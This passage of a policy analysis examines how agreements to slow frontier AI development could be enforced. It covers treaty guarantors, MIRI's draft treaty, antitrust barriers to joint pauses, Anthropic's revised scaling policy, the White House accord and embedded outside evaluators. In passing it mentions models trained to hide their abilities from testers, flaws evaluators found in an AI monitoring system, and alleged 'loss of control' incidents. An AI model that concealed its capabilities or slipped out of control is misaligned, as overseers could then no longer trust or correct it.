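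Partiality is a more serious difficulty. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for their defence, so they might cut off China but would be very reluctant to cut off the United States. China also claims Taiwan and would not accept its government as a guarantor. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, so China bears part of the penalty whether it cheats or not. The United States could relax those restrictions in return for verified limits and restore them after a violation, which would give China a reason to comply but would not restrain the United States.

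States that supply AI chips could be more useful as monitors than as guarantors. They could track every chip from the factory to the data centre and share the records with both the United States and China. They could also keep other countries out of the AI race while those two held back.

### Neutral states and scientists

States without leverage over chips could still mediate without guaranteeing the agreement. They could host talks, draft technical rules or receive secrets that neither rival would tell the other. For example, a neutral laboratory might test both countries' models and report only whether each was below an agreed danger level. Both countries would have to trust the laboratory not to leak and to notice if a developer had trained a model to hide its abilities.

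The history of nuclear test bans is an encouraging precedent. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, governments set up a group of scientific experts to study how to detect underground explosions. The group worked through the worst years of the late Cold War and ran several international trials. Its work became the basis of the seismic network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017 but could not stop them. The treaty has still not entered into force because the United States, China and several other states have not ratified it.

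AI now has the beginnings of a similar body. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Neither can bind a government, but scientists from both countries could use such a forum to agree on how to measure a model's abilities or what counts as a training run. If they did that before a crisis, the two governments would have fewer technical questions to argue about during it.

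### The enforcement clauses of a draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty combines most of these substitutes. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a monitored facility. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions.

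A state that suspected a violation would first ask for an explanation, which the accused would have to give within five days. The Council could then order more monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include hacking to sabotage a project, seizing chips and using military force to destroy them. Except in emergencies, states would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The attacker would also have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over.

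These clauses work best against weaker countries. The whole Council must agree to a surprise inspection, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site. The draft also requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions. If that includes finding a violation, neither power could be found in violation without its consent. The same problem affects a clause that would let the Council switch off chips remotely.

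The draft partly avoids this deadlock by letting each state act on its own. The technical body must give all its information to both the United States and China, which also run their own intelligence operations. A state with credible evidence may take Protective Actions without the Council's approval, and the Council reviews them afterwards. The treaty therefore has no guarantor between the two great powers. It relies on the same threat of sabotage as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with agreed limits on when and how to carry it out.

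States that accept the treaty would promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action, but they could have reason to break that promise. A government whose data centre has just been bombed will probably deny that it cheated, and it may fear that the attack is the start of a larger war. Restraint would matter most after a missile strike, but that is also when the promise would be least believable. States would be most likely to believe it after a small act of sabotage backed by evidence that both sides had already accepted.

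The draft faces legal objections too. It justifies early action by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. The draft also allows action against states that never joined, but a treaty cannot take away those states' right to object or defend themselves.

Scher and colleagues respond to some other criticisms. One is that if AI chips still exist, a state could break out of the treaty too quickly for others to stop it. They agree that if the chips and the factories were destroyed, breaking out might take a decade or more, but they think good verification and a firm will to enforce the rules would be enough, and would keep the benefits of existing AI. Another criticism is that tracking chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They reply that an uncontrolled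 race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. That comparison depends on their view that superintelligence could come soon, which many experts dispute.

They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. The early stages would let the two governments test inspections and chip tracking while each could still tolerate being wrong about the other.

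## Agreements among AI companies under a government that could enforce them

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so the US government can inspect them, fine them and shut them down. If Anthropic and OpenAI promised each other to delay their next models, a regulator with the right powers could enforce that promise. Nobody can enforce a promise between the United States and China. The US government is therefore a possible guarantor for the companies, but they don't know whether it will act.

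A government also has better ways to check on a company than on a foreign rival. It can demand records, question staff under oath and protect employees who report violations. Officials could use the company's logs to see what its data centres were computing, which they cannot see in satellite images.

### Four kinds of guarantee

| Form | What the government does | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
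| Contract | A court awards damages to a company whose partner broke their agreement | After a breach | Courts will not enforce an illegal agreement |
| Statute | A regulator or prosecutor penalizes any company that breaks a rule | Usually after a violation | The penalty may be smaller than the gain |
| Licensing | An agency decides whether a company may train or release a model | Beforehand | The agency may be slow, mistaken or too close to the industry |
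| Liability | A court makes a company compensate the people it has harmed | After the harm | The harm may exceed what the company can pay |

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and the company most eager to race has the least reason to sign. A statute covers that company too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing for regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

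Anthropic has also proposed something close to licensing. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, a government agency could block or withdraw models that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they fly. The rules would cover only large developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company $1 billion and adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a company that had to pay in full would run the test. If it could pay no more than $50 billion before going bankrupt, its expected loss would be $0.5 billion, so it would save money by skipping the test. The blogger thezvi reports with approval, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing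 the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and does not think that obeying the regulations should protect a company from lawsuits.

### How antitrust law discourages a joint slowdown

American AI companies that agree to slow development risk breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement that does nothing but limit output as illegal in nearly every case, whatever the companies' motives, and an agreement to delay new products looks very similar. Executives can go to prison for the worst offences, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

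In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. AI companies would answer that their delay, unlike the carmakers', would protect the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from a society of engineers, who had argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

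If a pause agreement is illegal, no court will award damages to a company whose partner breaks it. The government may even punish both companies for making the agreement.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A shared test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is much easier to defend than a promise not to train anything new for six months. Each company can also announce its own policy, and the courts protect companies that lobby together for a law. Companies therefore have a reason to prefer separate pledges or legislation to contracts. A company that doesn't want to slow down can also use antitrust law as a respectable excuse.

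*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on what developers should do when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, describes four schemes. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause under certain conditions, hire a single auditor and all pause if any model fails its tests, or pause because the law requires it. An agreement among the developers, with or without a shared auditor, raises the antitrust problem most directly, while a legal duty to pause avoids it.

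Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes what he wants as an antitrust waiver. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to sue them, but private plaintiffs still could, so a waiver that also blocked private suits would have to come from Congress. Even that waiver would only make the agreement legal, and someone would still have to penalize a company that broke it.

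### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pledge by a single company in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The company now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

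Anthropic's reasoning follows the prisoner's dilemma. If one developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. The argument is sound for that situation, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before keeping it meant falling behind.

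Opinions differ on whether Anthropic's policy was ever binding. An insider's personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The post admits that readers could easily get the impression of a firmer commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. In a comment on the LessWrong copy, one reader replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Some people had understood the text to promise more than it did, as happened with the Budapest Memorandum.

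A promise does little to bind a company that can rewrite it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes to the company's scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company. No outsider has to consent. By 8 July, the company had revised the policy to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Anthropic kept or added several smaller commitments in February. It promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to commission an outside review whenever a report covered a very capable model and left out important information. These commitments require much less sacrifice than a pause, so a good record of keeping them would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic would stop training when a rival was catching up. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the same argument about compliance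 with treaties.

### "We will if they will"

A company that is afraid to pause alone can promise to pause if its rivals do. Suppose there are three companies. A company that pauses loses 3 in business but makes the world safer, which is worth 2 to each of the three, including itself.

| Companies that pause | Payoff to each one that pauses | Payoff to each one that continues |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | – |
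| Two | 1 | 4 |
| One | −1 | 2 |
| None | – | 0 |

Whatever the others do, a company gains 1 by continuing, so all three continue and get nothing when they could have had 3 each.

If each of three AI companies promises to pause once the other two have paused, they may all wait forever, because none has to go first. A better pledge takes effect only when all three have signed it. Signing is then safe, because a company does not have to pause unless the other two have also signed. If the other two have already signed, the third gets a payoff of 3 if it signs and 0 if it does not.

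This removes the fear of pausing alone but not the temptation to cheat, since a company that secretly continued would get 4 instead of 3. A fine above 1 would deter cheating, and the threat that the other two would start again might also deter it. By the repeated-game condition, that threat is enough if δ is at least 0.25 and the others discover the cheating within one period.

Requiring all three signatures also gives each company a veto. The pledge could instead take effect with two, and those two would get 1 each, which is better than nothing. But the third would then stay out, because it would get 4 that way and only 3 by joining. A law avoids this choice because it doesn't need the third company's signature.

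Anthropic's current policy contains two conditional promises to delay, both weaker than the pledge in this example. Both concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under one of them, if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so it would not apply when the race is closest. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The condition may therefore seldom be met.

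Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument. If three companies adopted that clause and none of them yet had strong safeguards, none would have to act first. The clause may still help once most of the industry has improved, because it requires a company that has fallen behind to catch up. Anthropic would judge for itself whether either condition had been met.

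### What the companies have done since September

On 12 September Amodei proposed three steps for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. He called this "pacing the frontier", a phrase his essay links to a July open letter of the same name. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step immediately, whatever other companies did.

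Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither had endorsed the whole plan.

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of making sure problems are fixed. None of these four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It also has no common auditor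 or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a line saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

| Promise | Steps taken by early December |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: embedded evaluators | Six METR employees have had office space and broad internal access since October |
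| OpenAI: match that access | Four outside groups signed up on 16 November, with access that depends on their task |
| Accord: independent assessment | Anthropic and OpenAI have chosen their own assessors |
| Industry-wide pacing | Anthropic has delayed its next model by itself |

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. The others are Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says the arrangement supports its commitments under the accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged. Apollo, for example, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months rather than permanently, though OpenAI calls this a first phase.

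Anthropic took its most expensive step alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lays out principles for legislation and describes what the company has already done. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, and may wait longer. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It does not let a new model that advances the frontier help develop its successors for 14 days, except in safety work.

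These steps are evidence that a company may hold back even when its rivals don't. Google, for example, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. But a six-week delay is short, and Anthropic had reason to look responsible because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a much longer one.

### What auditors add if they cannot punish

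An evaluator inside a company can verify what the company does but cannot enforce anything. A bad report affects the company only if customers, employees, investors, rivals or officials respond to it. In the three-company example, a company gained 1 by cheating on a pause. If exposure cost the cheater 2 in lost business, evaluators would have to catch cheating at least half the time to deter it. If exposure cost only 0.5, even certain detection would not deter cheating.

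Evaluators need to be free to publish. The terms for METR that CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes are fairly strong. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require cuts in narrow categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

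OpenAI's pilot review, which METR and Redwood Research carried out in July and August, had weaker terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose the cuts on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The review may well have made OpenAI safer, because the company wanted to know about the flaws, but an outsider who doubted OpenAI's motives would have learned much less from it.

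Apollo will have more freedom to publish. OpenAI may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

The companies choose their own evaluators, who may hope to be invited back. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative points out that one of its funders was co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties would matter to a rival who had to rely on METR's work, even though they do not show that the work is biased. Evaluators are also limited by their small numbers. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," a security consultant says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent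 researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports, but large banks have whole teams of examiners, backed by a regulator who can order changes.

Auditors could be most useful to the rivals of the companies they audit. A company that promises to pause if others do needs good evidence of what the others are doing. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it could tell each company whether the other had kept to a limit without revealing how the other trains its models, as the mediator in Hörner and colleagues' model keeps each side's secrets. Both companies would first have to change their rules on what evaluators may disclose.

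### Laws with penalties

A public promise can have some legal force even if the company did not intend it to. American regulators can act against a company that deceives its customers, and claiming to follow a safety practice it has abandoned may count as deception. But a company can avoid this by announcing the change, as Anthropic did in February.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may have to pay up to $1 million for a violation. The state therefore enforces promises that the companies write themselves, which gives them a reason to promise less. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy.

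Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028, so hiring an auditor will no longer depend on a company's goodwill. But 2028 is a long way off when the industry releases new models every few months. Two California bills of 2025 show how a state could regulate auditors too. As introduced, SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. That would have rewarded companies for passing an audit, but it could also have left victims without compensation if the auditor was careless. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. That would partly address the question of who audits the auditors, which Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI audits, raises about the White House accord in *Schellman CEO*.

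The European Union can impose larger penalties. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If breaking a rule earned that company $2.5 billion in extra profit, it would still gain $1 billion after paying the maximum fine. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which is probably a stronger threat.

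Officials can act against AI companies without new laws written for AI. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Independent evaluators could supply evidence for cases like this. That would make their reports more powerful, but it might make companies less willing to give them access.

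### Whether Washington will act as guarantor

The US government easily meets Walter's requirement that a guarantor have enough force, but it has shown less interest and resolve. Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In June he had signed an order that asked companies for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes that scheme as voluntary. It also says that a new federal task force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be around the beginning of February.

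Amodei now wants Congress to require risk assessments, tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety standards that companies must meet before going further. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successors. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is too weak and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

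Other critics distrust the guarantor or the people asking for one. The American Conservative argues that costly rules would turn today's leading companies into a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei talks at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Limiting the rules to the largest developers reduces the burden on small rivals, and courts can review an agency's decisions. But a government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use that power against a critic's harmless model.

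### Companies beyond the government's reach

American law can stop three American companies from breaking an agreement to pause, but cannot make a Chinese company pause with them. Suppose a foreign rival keeps going and takes business worth 2 from each American company. The joint pause is then worth 1 to each of them instead of 3. If the rival took more than 3 from each, all three would prefer no pause, even with perfect enforcement at home.

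Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and a slowdown only in the United States would reduce that lead. If his waiting period delayed each new generation of models by the full 60 to 90 days, the delays would add up to six to nine months over three generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

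A government has some power over foreign companies that want to sell to its citizens. The EU's rules, for example, apply to American and Chinese models on the European market. But a ban on sales achieves little if a company keeps its most capable model for its own research or publishes the model's files for anyone to run.

A government can sustain a pause among its own companies only if it has an agreement with other governments or a lasting lead over foreign rivals. Amodei favours tighter controls on chip exports to lengthen the lead. A game-theory preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, cited by The New Indian Express, supports a different approach. In one of its scenarios, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see losing control of AI as more harmful, but not when it has fewer chips. That result depends on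 the model's assumptions, and fewer chips could still let American companies wait longer. But it suggests that telling Beijing about incidents like the Hugging Face break-in might do more for a pause than further export controls.
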